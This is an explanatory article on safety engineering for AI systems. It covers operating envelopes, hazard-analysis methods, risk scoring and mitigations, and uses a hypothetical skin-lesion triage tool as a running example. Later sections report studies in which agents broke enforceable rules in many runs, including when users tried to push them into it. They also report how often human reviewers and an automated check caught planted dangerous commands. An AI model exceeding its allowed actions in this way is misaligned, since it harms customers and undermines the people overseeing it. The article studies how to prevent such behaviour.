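Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on invented envelopes whose true shape they knew. They sampled 1,000 points from each and compared the result with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. On a banana-shaped envelope, the method's region scored 0.78 for overlap with the true one (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.34 for the hull. On a ring, the two scored about the same. An older statistical technique, kernel density estimation, ranked points slightly better than the new method on all four two-dimensional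 shapes. The new method's appeal is that it gives the same envelope whatever order the records come in, which matters to a certifier. It performed poorly in five dimensions, where a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly included 86% of the points outside the true envelope, so step 6 is essential.

The second test used simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. At the 10% threshold, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known envelope. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical envelope and 46% inside the horizontal one, because the records contained no states from large parts of either.

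In a separate trial, the researchers excluded a dangerous region, where another aircraft is within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of its closest approach. The convex hull misclassified 55% of the points there as inside. The new method misclassified 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given examples from the region labeled as outside.

Christensen and colleagues also proved that the derived region converges on the true one as records accumulate. The proof assumes that the records are independent and spread evenly over the true envelope, but real flights presumably cluster in common situations. The experiments didn't test mislabelled records or conditions that change after development. People still choose the parameters and how to represent them. For example, the method treats bearings of 179 and −179 degrees as far apart, although they differ by only 2 degrees.

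For Ryan and McDermid's purposes, the method's main limitation is that it doesn't examine the collision-avoidance model. It finds where data exist, so it can show whether a condition resembles the data but not whether the model handles that condition correctly. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe condition that appears among the acceptable records stays inside the derived envelope. Data-derived boundaries may be more precise than written ones, but they aren't the model's actual limits.

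### Conditions that the data lack

A derived envelope can reveal some of the gaps in its own data. Christensen and colleagues suggest looking for regions with low scores, where records are sparse. But a sparse region is a gap only if the system is supposed to work there, which can't be determined from the data. The researchers knew how much of the collision-avoidance envelope was missing only because they had an independent description of it.

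If a parameter never varies in the data, the derived envelope may omit it. In every vertical record the other aircraft was flying level, so the researchers left its rate of climb out of the calculation. The score is therefore the same whether the other aircraft is level or climbing, and someone has to add the restriction to level flight by hand. The omission is even harder to notice when nobody recorded the parameter.

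Starting from the written envelope and checking the data against it exposes more gaps. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), Rabe proposes turning the envelope into a set of scenarios and matching each one to the records that show it. If a scenario has too few records or none, the developer knows what to collect. The paper is a doctoral research plan, and the trials on public driving datasets have not yet been run. The method can only find gaps in scenarios that somebody has written down, so developers also need to work from the data to the envelope and do some probing of the model.

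The invented skin-lesion company can try all three. It checks its 24,000 training photographs against its envelope and removes 3,100 that were taken with phones. Only 85 of the rest show the darkest skin type, so it starts collecting more of those. Its records have no field for tattoos, so staff look through a sample by hand, find no tattoos, and add tattooed skin to the "outside" column.

Next, the engineers alter some photographs slightly to see what changes the tool's suggestion. Small changes in brightness do nothing, but a pen ring around a mole sometimes turns "urgent" into "routine". Some clinics draw such rings before they take the picture. The envelope gets a new row:

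| Attribute | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pen marks | None in the picture | Any in the picture |

The engineers could easily describe this weakness because they had tested only changes they could name. The same test would miss a weakness to a pattern of pixels that has no name.

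## Using the envelope to find hazards

The skin-lesion company learned about pen rings because its engineers happened to try one, but a search for hazards should depend less on luck. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, notes that engineers usually list hazards by brainstorming and drawing on experience with similar systems. For a new kind of AI system, there may be little such experience. Khlaaf proposes dividing the operating envelope into categories and working through them systematically.

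### Khlaaf's procedure

In order, the steps are:

1. Fix the application and the level of the system under study. The level might be the product's specification, its design, its code, its hardware, or its operation and maintenance.
2. Go through every category and subcategory, including those that don't look risky, and consider what hazards could arise when they interact.
3. For each hazard, write down its source, its trigger, the subcategories it involves and its possible effects.
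4. Rate its severity and frequency, and combine the two into a hazard risk index.
5. Propose mitigations and turn them into safety requirements.
6. Score the hazard again with the mitigations in place, and repeat if too much risk remains.

Because of step 1, a general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each application. Khlaaf argues for this because the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different fields. Organisations typically split the work among people from policy, safety, security, engineering and law.

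Khlaaf gives sample lists for five categories:

| Category | Entries | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 17 | The field of use | Human health, law, journalism and media |
| Users and agents | 16 | People who build the system, use it or appear in its data | End user, data subject, data labeller |
| Vector | 17 | The part of the system where a hazard arises or spreads | Sensor, training data, source code, user interface |
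| Protected characteristics | 19 | Traits on which people suffer discrimination | Age, disability, language, race |
| Assets | 7 | Things the organisation needs to protect | Computing power, data, staff, money |

The list of users and agents has nine entries for the "human in the loop" alone, including people who correct the system, are accountable for it or slow it down. Khlaaf argues that developers often add a human without specifying what the human is for, which obscures the risks. The skin-lesion envelope has this weakness because it requires a doctor to read every output but doesn't specify whether the doctor should catch the tool's mistakes or just sign off.

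The five lists contain no ranges or limits, so a developer still needs an envelope with measurable conditions. Khlaaf encourages users to add their own categories, and the rows of that envelope are the obvious ones to add.

Yu and colleagues describe the usual product of a hazard analysis as a table of causes, hazards and potential harms, with extra fields for particular methods. In Khlaaf's table the extra fields are the five categories. She gives three examples:

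| Source and hazard | Trigger | Subcategories | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training: the dataset doesn't properly represent some groups | Someone uses a skin-cancer classifier on non-white skin | Human health; end user; training data; race; data | The classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign |
| Implementation: an invalid value replaces the speed limit in a driverless car's planning software | A calculation lacks precision and returns "not a number" | Transport; model user; source code; no protected characteristic; system components | Uncontrolled acceleration, injury or death |
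| Human rights: a data labeller has to read material that promotes hate crimes against people of the labeller's gender identity | The company uses the material to train a model | Marketing; human in the loop (fine-tuning); training data; gender identity; staff | Distress and possibly long-term mental illness |

The best argument for the method is the range of people for whom it identifies hazards. A developer could discover the skin-cancer hazard by testing the classifier on patients with different skin tones, but no test of a finished model would reveal the harm to the labeller, which happens before the model exists.

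The severity scale also covers lost assets and environmental damage, but for people it runs as follows:

| Category | Name | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability |
| 2 | Critical | Incitement, manipulation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential errors for many people |
| 3 | Major | Injury, or consequential errors for a few people |
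| 4 | Minor | Injury or error without long-term harm |

The frequency levels are A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) and E (improbable). Combined with the four severity categories, they give 20 possible labels. Khlaaf's index table calls categories 3 and 4 "marginal" and "negligible" instead of "major" and "minor". The numbers match, so the labels are unaffected, but a team should pick one set of names.

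### Too many combinations

Multiplying the lengths of the five lists gives 17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 = 614,992 combinations. Fixing the application leaves 36,176. At one minute each, a team would need about 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. The full count is higher because an assessor can also enter "N/A", as Khlaaf does for the driverless car. Allowing "N/A" for protected characteristics alone raises the number to 38,080.

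Most of the combinations are useless. It is hard to think of a hazard that involves source code, a data owner, marital status and money all at once. Experts therefore have to choose which combinations to examine, and Khlaaf gives no rule for choosing.

A team could borrow a shortcut from software testing and consider only pairs. With the application fixed, the other four lists contain 1,263 pairs of entries from different lists, which would take about 21 hours to consider at a minute each. The pair "training data" and "race" is enough to suggest the skin-cancer hazard. The team would miss hazards that need three conditions, but it would have considered every entry on the lists.

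### Scoring the hazards

Khlaaf rates the skin-cancer hazard 2B, which means critical and probable. The severity is debatable, because a missed skin cancer can kill and death belongs in category 1. But 2 is reasonable if the outcome is a delayed diagnosis, which would be much more common than a death. An assessor should pair each severity with the probability of that outcome. The same hazard might then be rated 2B for delayed diagnoses and 1D for deaths.

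The probability is harder to estimate. Khlaaf leaves this outside the scope of her paper, and Yu and colleagues explain why it is difficult. Engineers often consider the failure rate of ordinary software impossible to quantify, because its failures come from design errors rather than wear. Developers can measure an error rate for a learned model, because its performance is statistical. However, many of its hazards come from situations that nobody considered in training, and a test set may not contain those either.

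Suppose the skin-lesion company has twelve test photographs of cancers on the darkest skin type, and the tool misses two. The miss rate is 17%, but with so few photographs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. Khlaaf's "occasional" level has an upper limit of 10%, so the hazard could be a C, a B or perhaps even an A.

The rating also depends on the denominator the company uses. If one in 500 lesions photographed on this skin type is a cancer, the tool misses a cancer in about one photograph in 3,000. That is below the "occasional" level, which starts at one in a thousand, so the same test result supports a D when counted per photograph. A rating is only meaningful if the assessor records whether it is per cancer, per photograph or per year.

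Khlaaf describes the index as based on the product of probability and severity. Yu and colleagues give the same formula, R = P × S, alongside a matrix. The formula works if both quantities are numbers on suitable scales, but Khlaaf's index is a grid of labels such as 1D and 2B, which can't be multiplied out. An organisation has to decide for itself whether 1D is worse than 2B. It also can't add the labels to get a total, although Yu and colleagues point out that a system may have to meet a limit on its total risk as well as on each hazard.

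The levels are also wide. "Occasional" covers a hundredfold range of probabilities, so a mitigation that cut a hazard's probability from 9% to 0.2% would leave its label unchanged. The index is good enough for deciding which hazards to work on first, but a team needs the estimates behind the labels to judge whether a mitigation worked.

Khlaaf doesn't report a trial of the procedure. She scores one hazard in her template, as 2B, and leaves the columns for its mitigations and new score empty. She warns against relying on hazard analysis alone and recommends other techniques for problems that arise when the parts of a system interact.

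### Searching for failures of control

One technique that Khlaaf recommends is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for AI and tried it on three systems. The one closest to the skin-lesion tool is a Dutch early-warning system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. The analysis has four steps:

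1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the sepsis system, the losses include injury to a baby, wasted time, damage to a physician's reputation and a breach of privacy. One hazard is that a clinician misdiagnoses the patient. Analysts then turn each hazard round into a constraint that the system has to satisfy, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains.
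2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Take each control action in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. Someone might take it when they shouldn't, fail to take it, take it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through missing feedback, a faulty part or a user's misunderstanding. These explanations lead to safety requirements.

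Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the sepsis model alone could find acceptable accuracy. The misdiagnosis arises when a clinician misreads an imperfect alert or trusts it too much, so an analyst has to study the model and the clinician together. The diagram also depends on hospital policy, because an alert that physicians may ignore is only advice, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect controlling them.

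They also identified changes in a model's abilities as a kind of cause that traditional STPA does not usually consider. A developer may retrain a model, or people may start using it for more things, before anyone updates the safeguards.

STPA takes a lot of work. Rismani met researchers every month for eight months to analyse an insulin-dosing system, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people to analyse image generators. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* also calls the method labour-intensive, and proposes using language models to help. The results also depend heavily on the analyst, who decides which losses count and what to include in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts work separately and compare their lists, but in their own study one person carried out all three analyses and the others reviewed them.

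### Hazards without faults

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It has separate terms for a weakness in the system, a gap in the specification and the condition that exposes them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to a hypothetical case in which a driverless car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them.

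| Term | In the example |
|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps to its lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake |
| Hazardous event | The car hits the pedestrian |
| Functional insufficiency | The car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do |
| Specification insufficiency | The specification doesn't mention hidden areas that could contain pedestrians |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian is in a hidden area |

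The car's envelope included both pedestrians and parked vehicles, but the specification didn't account for a vehicle hiding a person. This is another problem of interacting conditions, though here the analysts found the missing combination by thinking through a particular scene. They could then require the training data to contain labelled hidden areas.

Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing the car's behaviour before considering how engineers will build it. A collision at this spot is equally bad whether the cause is a learned model, a weak sensor or an incomplete specification. If analysts began with the model, they might look only for errors in recognising pedestrians and miss the gap in the specification. The example is deliberately small and leaves out risk scoring.

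In the skin-lesion example, the pen ring is the triggering condition, and the tool's reaction to it is the functional insufficiency. The specification insufficiency was that the first envelope didn't include pen marks. The company has fixed the specification, but the tool still reacts to the ring.

### Comparing the methods

Neither Khlaaf nor Rismani and colleagues tested whether their method finds more hazards than another method. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) did compare STPA with two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis. In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the engineer asks how each component could fail and what would follow. Khlaaf considers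 both unsuitable for AI because engineers developed them for hardware that fails at random.

The participants were 21 students in three groups. Each group applied each of the three techniques to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in the groups' final reports.

| Technique | Average share of all requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
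|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. STPA took longest, but the students using it produced slightly more requirements per minute than those using the other techniques.

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which would happen if the researchers pooled the reports without removing duplicates, or if no two techniques led to the same requirement. The second seems unlikely, so the column probably shows which technique produced the longest lists rather than how much of a complete list each one found. STPA led failure modes and effects analysis by only seven percentage points on types of requirement, where duplicates shouldn't matter. Each average also comes from only three group reports,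 written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a 2014 case study in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to analyze an aircraft's wheel brakes. They identified hazards that the standard aerospace process had omitted, particularly ones involving software and people. However, Leveson invented STPA, so this was not an independent comparison.

None of this work includes a count of the hazards that different methods find in an AI system, so a team can only choose between methods by what each one focuses on. Khlaaf's lists help people remember victims they might forget, STPA helps them find missing feedback and misplaced trust, and the ISO 21448 terms help them find conditions that the envelope's author overlooked. Because these strengths are so different, spending a day on each method is probably better than spending three days on one.

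### When a hazard changes the envelope

Khlaaf's procedure searches a defined envelope for hazards. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for farm machines in which the search can also change the envelope. The envelope depends on what the machine has to do, what it can do, and what a hazard analysis has found. Developers write a first version, compare it with imagined scenes, revise the envelope or the scenes, and repeat until no new scene requires a change.

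Felske and colleagues' main example is a driverless tractor that tills stubble fields. The first version of its operating envelope allowed any field in Europe. They then imagined a tractor in the foothills of the Austrian Alps, a pedestrian crossing a snowy field, and a very tall person half hidden by crop residue. So they limited the slope to 10%, excluded snow and frozen soil, and excluded people 2 metres or taller, because the imagined software might take them for trees. Later they ruled out visibility below 50 metres and limited the tractor to Germany, since collecting data on all of Europe's conditions would be too complex. They left the hazard analysis itself out of the example and assumed a documented reason for each change.

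Some of these exclusions would make people safer, because a farmer can keep the tractor out of Austria and off snowy ground. But excluding tall people from the envelope doesn't stop them from walking into a field, and a tractor that misclassifies one as a tree can't detect that it has left its envelope. That exclusion only changes what the manufacturer has promised. Felske and colleagues were more realistic in their second example, a wheat harvester. Their first version of the envelope allowed people in the field only if they were inside farm machinery. After imagining walkers and spectators, they accepted that nobody could effectively keep people out, so they expanded the envelope to include people outside machinery.

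Narrowing the envelope therefore reduces risk only if someone can keep the system out of the excluded condition, or if the system or its user can notice the condition in time. Developers should check this before they remove a hazard from the list.

### The skin-lesion tool's hazards

The hypothetical company sets the application to human health and the level to operation in a clinic. It starts with Khlaaf's 2B entry, which closely matches the tool. Only 85 of the training photographs, 0.4% of the total, show the darkest skin. The company treats the 2B rating as provisional until it has more than twelve test pictures of cancers on that skin type.

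Next, the team works through pairs of entries from Khlaaf's lists. For "human in the loop" and "user interface", it asks what happens if the doctor sees the word "routine" before examining the mole. For "maintenance" and "sensor", it considers that an update to the camera's software might change the colours in its pictures. The camera would still be a Corvane D2, so those pictures would be inside the envelope.

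The team then draws a control diagram in which the tool advises the doctor, the doctor refers the patient, and a specialist makes the diagnosis. For the referral, the team asks the questions from step 3 of STPA. Failing to refer a patient with cancer is unsafe, but so is referring too many healthy patients, because it fills the specialist's appointments. The diagram has no arrow from the specialist back to the company, so the company would never hear about a cancer that the tool missed.

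| Hazard | Trigger | Possible effect | Provisional index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data include few pictures of the darkest skin | A clinic photographs a mole on a patient with that skin type | The tool misses a cancer and treatment starts late | 2B |
| The tool is sensitive to pen rings | Staff mark the mole before taking the picture | "Urgent" becomes "routine" | 2C (outside the envelope) |
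| The doctor relies on the tool | "Routine" appears before the doctor has examined the mole | The doctor overlooks a cancer that an unaided examination would have caught | 2C |
| The camera's colours change | The manufacturer updates the camera's software | The tool makes more errors in every clinic with the update | 2D |
| The tool recommends too many referrals | It sees many harmless but unusual moles | Patients with cancer wait longer for a specialist | 3B |
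| The company doesn't hear about missed cancers | The specialist reports only to the clinic | Other hazards last longer | None |

Except for the 2B, the frequencies are little more than guesses, and the company marks them as such. The company gives the missing feedback no index because it harms nobody directly. The missing feedback makes the other hazards worse by letting them continue, and a table that scores each hazard separately has no good way to show that effect.

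The hazard with the camera's colours leads to a new row in the envelope:

| Attribute | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | The version that the company has tested | Any other version |

The camera stores its software version with each picture, so the company can enforce the envelope's row on software version. It can't exclude the doctor's reliance on the tool this way, because that hazard can arise even when every condition in the envelope is met. The company therefore needs a mitigation that works inside the envelope.

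## Matching mitigations to hazards inside the envelope

The skin-lesion company can't exclude doctors who trust the tool too much, so it has to change how the tool works. For that hazard, the company recorded that "routine" appears before the doctor has examined the mole, and it assigned a provisional index of 2C. Khlaaf would have the company propose a mitigation, turn it into a safety requirement and then score the hazard again.

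The proposed mitigation is for the doctor to decide whether to refer the patient before seeing the tool's suggestion. A tester couldn't check that, because a doctor might claim to have decided first when the suggestion was already on the screen. The safety requirement is therefore stricter: the tool shall not display a suggestion until the doctor has saved a referral decision for that lesion. A tester can try to break this in an afternoon, for example by reopening old cases.

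Passing the test shows only that the screen works as specified. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard behind Khlaaf's index, requires developers to verify that a mitigation is in place and to validate that it is effective. Suppose the company runs a trial in which three groups of doctors examine the same 500 photographs of cancers. Compared with doctors who work without the tool, those who see its suggestion first miss 30 more cancers, and those who make their own decision before seeing it miss 10 more. Deciding first therefore reduces the estimated harm from relying on the tool from 6% of cancers to 2%. Both figures count as "occasional", so the hazard is still a 2C.

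A doctor could still downgrade an urgent referral after seeing the tool's suggestion of "routine". The company could prevent this by hiding any suggestion less urgent than the doctor's own decision. But then the tool could only add referrals, and the company has listed too many referrals as a 3B hazard.

### What earns a lower score

A mitigation can remove a hazard, make it less likely, limit the harm it causes, or keep the system away from it. Each of these needs different evidence.

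| Effect | Example | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the hazard | A bank's agent has no tool for closing accounts | No other tool or route leads to the same result |
| Lowers the probability | More training pictures of an under-represented skin type | A lower error rate in the conditions of the envelope, measured per the same unit as before, with its uncertainty |
| Limits the severity | The clinic photographs every "routine" mole again after six weeks | The worst realistic outcome is now milder, so here that a six-week delay rarely does lasting harm |
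| Narrows the envelope | No photographs with pen marks | Someone can enforce the exclusion, and the excluded cases are no worse off |

The Department of Defense ranks mitigations by how effective they generally are. Eliminating the hazard through design comes first, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding an engineered safety device and adding a warning device. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the department advises against relying on them alone when the harm could be critical or catastrophic. The company's main protection against missed cancers is a doctor's review, which is a procedure and so belongs to the lowest-ranked group.

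The standard also has a sixth frequency level, F, which Khlaaf's table omits. It is for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training or warning can reduce a hazard to this level.

A matrix in the standard then converts each index into a risk level. A 2B is high, a 2C or a 1D is serious, and a 2D is medium. Only hazards in the mildest severity category can be rated low. A developer who makes a critical harm extremely improbable can therefore reduce the risk only to medium, and someone with the proper authority must formally accept that remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

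### From a limit on harm to a demand on the model

A requirement such as "the tool shall miss fewer cancers" can't be tested until somebody decides how many it may miss. Aviation engineers set such a limit by working backwards from the amount of harm the whole system is allowed to cause. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network checks each image for the sign.

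A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots should see the sign anyway. Aviation guidance allows a failure of that severity about once in 1,000 flight hours. The paper divides this allowance among the parts of the system and adjusts for the number of signs on an average flight, which gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

The detector has little more than a second to confirm a sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and about 20 more while braking, and the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. In the time left for detection, the network processes 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6.

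Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. The system fails if there are 7 or more misses. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here i is the number of misses, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The results for three miss rates are:

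| Misses per image (p) | Probability of failure | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | A quarter of it |
| 0.124 | 0.0002 | Equal to it |
| 0.2 | 0.0039 | Almost 20 times as high |

The paper therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images. It also calculates how many images a test needs for the measured miss rate to be within ε = 0.012 of the true one, with at most a δ = 0.001 chance of a larger error. This ε is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. A standard inequality gives ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), or 26,393 independent images. This is a worst-case figure, and the paper notes that other methods might need fewer.

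The network is allowed to miss the sign in ten per cent of images because it gets twelve chances to find it. But images taken within about a second of each other are nearly identical, so glare that hides the sign in one probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network either finds the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all of them, the probability of failure is 0.1, which is 500 times the limit. The paper acknowledges that the images aren't independent. It defends the formula as a way to set requirements, but says that testers can't use it to verify that a system meets them. Testers also have to run whole approaches and count the signs that the system misses. To show a rate below one in 5,000 with 95% confidence, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

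The derivation also leaves out false alarms. If five hits were enough to confirm a sign, the network could miss the sign in about 17% of images and still meet the limit, but the system would probably warn pilots about more signs that weren't there. The paper says that leaving out false alarms makes its requirements too optimistic.

The skin-lesion tool gets one photograph, and the doctor is the only second check. Suppose the company will accept 1% of cancers getting past both. If doctors catch half of the tool's misses, the tool may miss 2% of cancers. If they catch only a tenth, because they have seen the word "routine", it may miss only 1.1%. As with the twelve images, the second check helps much less if it tends to fail when the first one does.

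### Limits that software enforces

A company can tell an agent in its instructions never to refund more than $50, or it can set a $50 cap in the payment software. The cap is more reliable because it holds even if the model misreads the instruction or a customer talks it into an exception. Giving an agent read-only access to a database works the same way, as does leaving out a tool it doesn't need. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) extends the idea to what a model can be asked. A medical-advice system has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so it should be unable to.

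Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how far such limits can go. They call them symbolic guardrails, meaning checks made by ordinary program code rather than by another AI model. They began with 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, of which 61% gave the agent no safety rules and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Program code can only enforce rules that are stated specifically, so the rest of the study used three agents with specific rules: an airline booking agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had none of its own, so the researchers had language models write some, partly through an automated version of STPA.

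The researchers judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules. The share was highest for the car assistant (17 of 18) and lowest for medical records (34 of 57). Most of these 93 rules needed only a simple check before a tool runs, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Others needed a fixed confirmation step or a standard message in place of the model's own wording. Only five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking information flow or controlling the order of the agent's tool calls.

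Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the guardrails. The agents had the full rules in their instructions both times.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed, without guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
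| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, with users trying to break the rules | 50 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the guardrails on, no run broke an enforced rule, which was guaranteed because the code rejects every action that would break one. The agents also didn't complete fewer tasks, which is the more useful finding. The improvements were statistically significant for the car and medical agents but not for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent can find a permitted way to finish the job because the error message explains which rule the action would have broken.

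Narrower tools also reduced rule violations in the medical benchmark. In the benchmark's original design, the agent wrote its own web requests using two general-purpose tools, and it broke a rule in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of hostile ones. Giving it eight specific tools instead, with no other guardrails, reduced these rates to 23% and 62%.

The rates of rule-breaking are uncertain. Some checks needed information that the agent's original tools didn't require, and the researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply it afterwards, so some of those runs may have harmed nobody. Newer models would presumably break fewer rules, since replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the airline agent's rate by more than half. But a lower rate doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow the rules, and a bank may care more about whether an agent can ever empty the wrong account than about how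 often it does.

Code couldn't enforce the other 33 rules, which included staying neutral in tone, not inventing facts and judging whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation. Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. For example, Hong and colleagues describe blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check this, but it would frustrate many customers with a fair claim. Writing the check can also take expertise. The researchers left out ten of the enforceable medical rules because they lacked the clinical knowledge to fill in details such as the right dosage units.

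A software limit can also be weaker than it appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43% of active command-line users of the coding agent had let it run any program in a language such as Python without asking. Anthropic treats this as essentially equivalent to permission to run any command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Before a team scores a hazard as removed, it has to check what the remaining tools can do, separately and together.

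### When human approval counts

Software can force an agent to wait for a person's approval, but the protection then depends on the person. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of its coding agent's requests to take a single action. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But in the company's test, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and did worse as a session went on.

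Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission requests and give the reader something to disagree with. This suggests asking for approval only at the few points where a decision matters. A spending cap can help by letting small refunds go through automatically, so that a person sees only the large ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby also describe automation bias, in which people who supervise an automated system tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. A person and an AI system may also understand the same situation differently, which makes it harder for the person to notice that the system has gone wrong.

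Human approval should therefore lower a hazard's score only if the reviewer has the relevant information, enough time and the authority to refuse, and the team has measured how often reviewers catch real errors. Without that measurement, the team should score the hazard as though there were no reviewer. The skin-lesion company's rule that doctors decide first helps because they can't complete a case just by clicking "accept".

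Developers can also have another model do the reviewing. Anthropic has made an automated check the default for many users, and in the company's own test it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic sells the product, but the difference is large. The check can make a hazard less likely but can't remove it, because the reviewing model also makes mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

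### Better data or a narrower envelope

The skin-lesion company still has its 2B hazard, the cancers that the tool may miss on the darkest skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pooled earlier results, found that real tools were also less accurate on darker skin, by 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It attributes the gap mainly to the shortage of darker skin in the training data.

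The company could collect better data. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* recommends more pictures of darker skin and training methods that give under-represented groups more weight. It also recommends reporting missed cancers and false alarms separately for each skin type. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* adds that researchers should decide on these comparisons in advance, state the uncertainty and include enough of the rarer cancers. The company could, for example, require the tool to miss no more than 5% of at least 200 confirmed cancers on the darkest skin type. If the tool missed ten of 200, its true miss rate would probably be between 2% and 9%, which is enough to change the 2B to a 2C.

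If one lesion in 500 is a cancer, finding 200 such cancers in ordinary clinics would mean photographing about 100,000 lesions on this skin type. The company could instead photograph patients at specialist hospitals who already have a diagnosis, but their cancers may be more advanced and easier to recognise than those a family doctor sees. Reaching level D, below one miss in a thousand cancers, would require testing about 3,000 cancers without a miss.

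The company could instead change one row of the envelope to exclude the darkest skin type. This could be done in a morning and would remove the 2B from its risk register.

Doctors would still have to assess the excluded patients' moles, but without the tool. Suppose doctors working alone miss 25 of every 100 cancers on the darkest skin. If they would miss 15 with the tool's help, excluding these patients means ten more missed cancers. If they would miss 35 with the tool, because they believe it when it wrongly suggests "routine", excluding the patients prevents ten missed cancers. The risk register shows the same improvement in both cases, because it lists only hazards that involve the tool. The company can't tell which case applies, since it has tested the tool on only twelve of these cancers and hasn't measured how doctors perform with it.

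Excluded patients could also lose a faster route to a specialist. According to NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says a triage tool could free up dermatologists' time and shorten waits. One respondent in NICE's *consultation comments and responses* pointed out that late diagnoses outside the urgent route already fall disproportionately on older, Black and Asian people.

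Narrowing an envelope therefore improves safety only if the people or situations it excludes are at least as safe without the system. Excluding pen marks easily passes this test, because staff can wipe off the ring and take another picture. Whether Waymo's freeway ban passes depends on how safely human drivers make those trips instead. Nobody has the evidence to say whether excluding the darkest skin type passes.

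The exclusion would also be hard to enforce. Someone at the clinic would have to decide whether a patient's skin is the darkest type or the second darkest, and two nurses may disagree.

NICE chose another option for DERM, a real tool that assesses skin lesions in adults referred urgently for suspected cancer. Its recommendations allow the health service to use DERM while researchers gather more evidence, but ask for a healthcare professional to review the cases of people with black or brown skin. NICE's draft had also called for research into how accurate such tools are for these patients, and for comparisons with and without a professional's review. These patients keep access to the service, and their cases can help fill the gap in the evidence. The review takes some of the time DERM was meant to save, because the professional has to actually assess each case.

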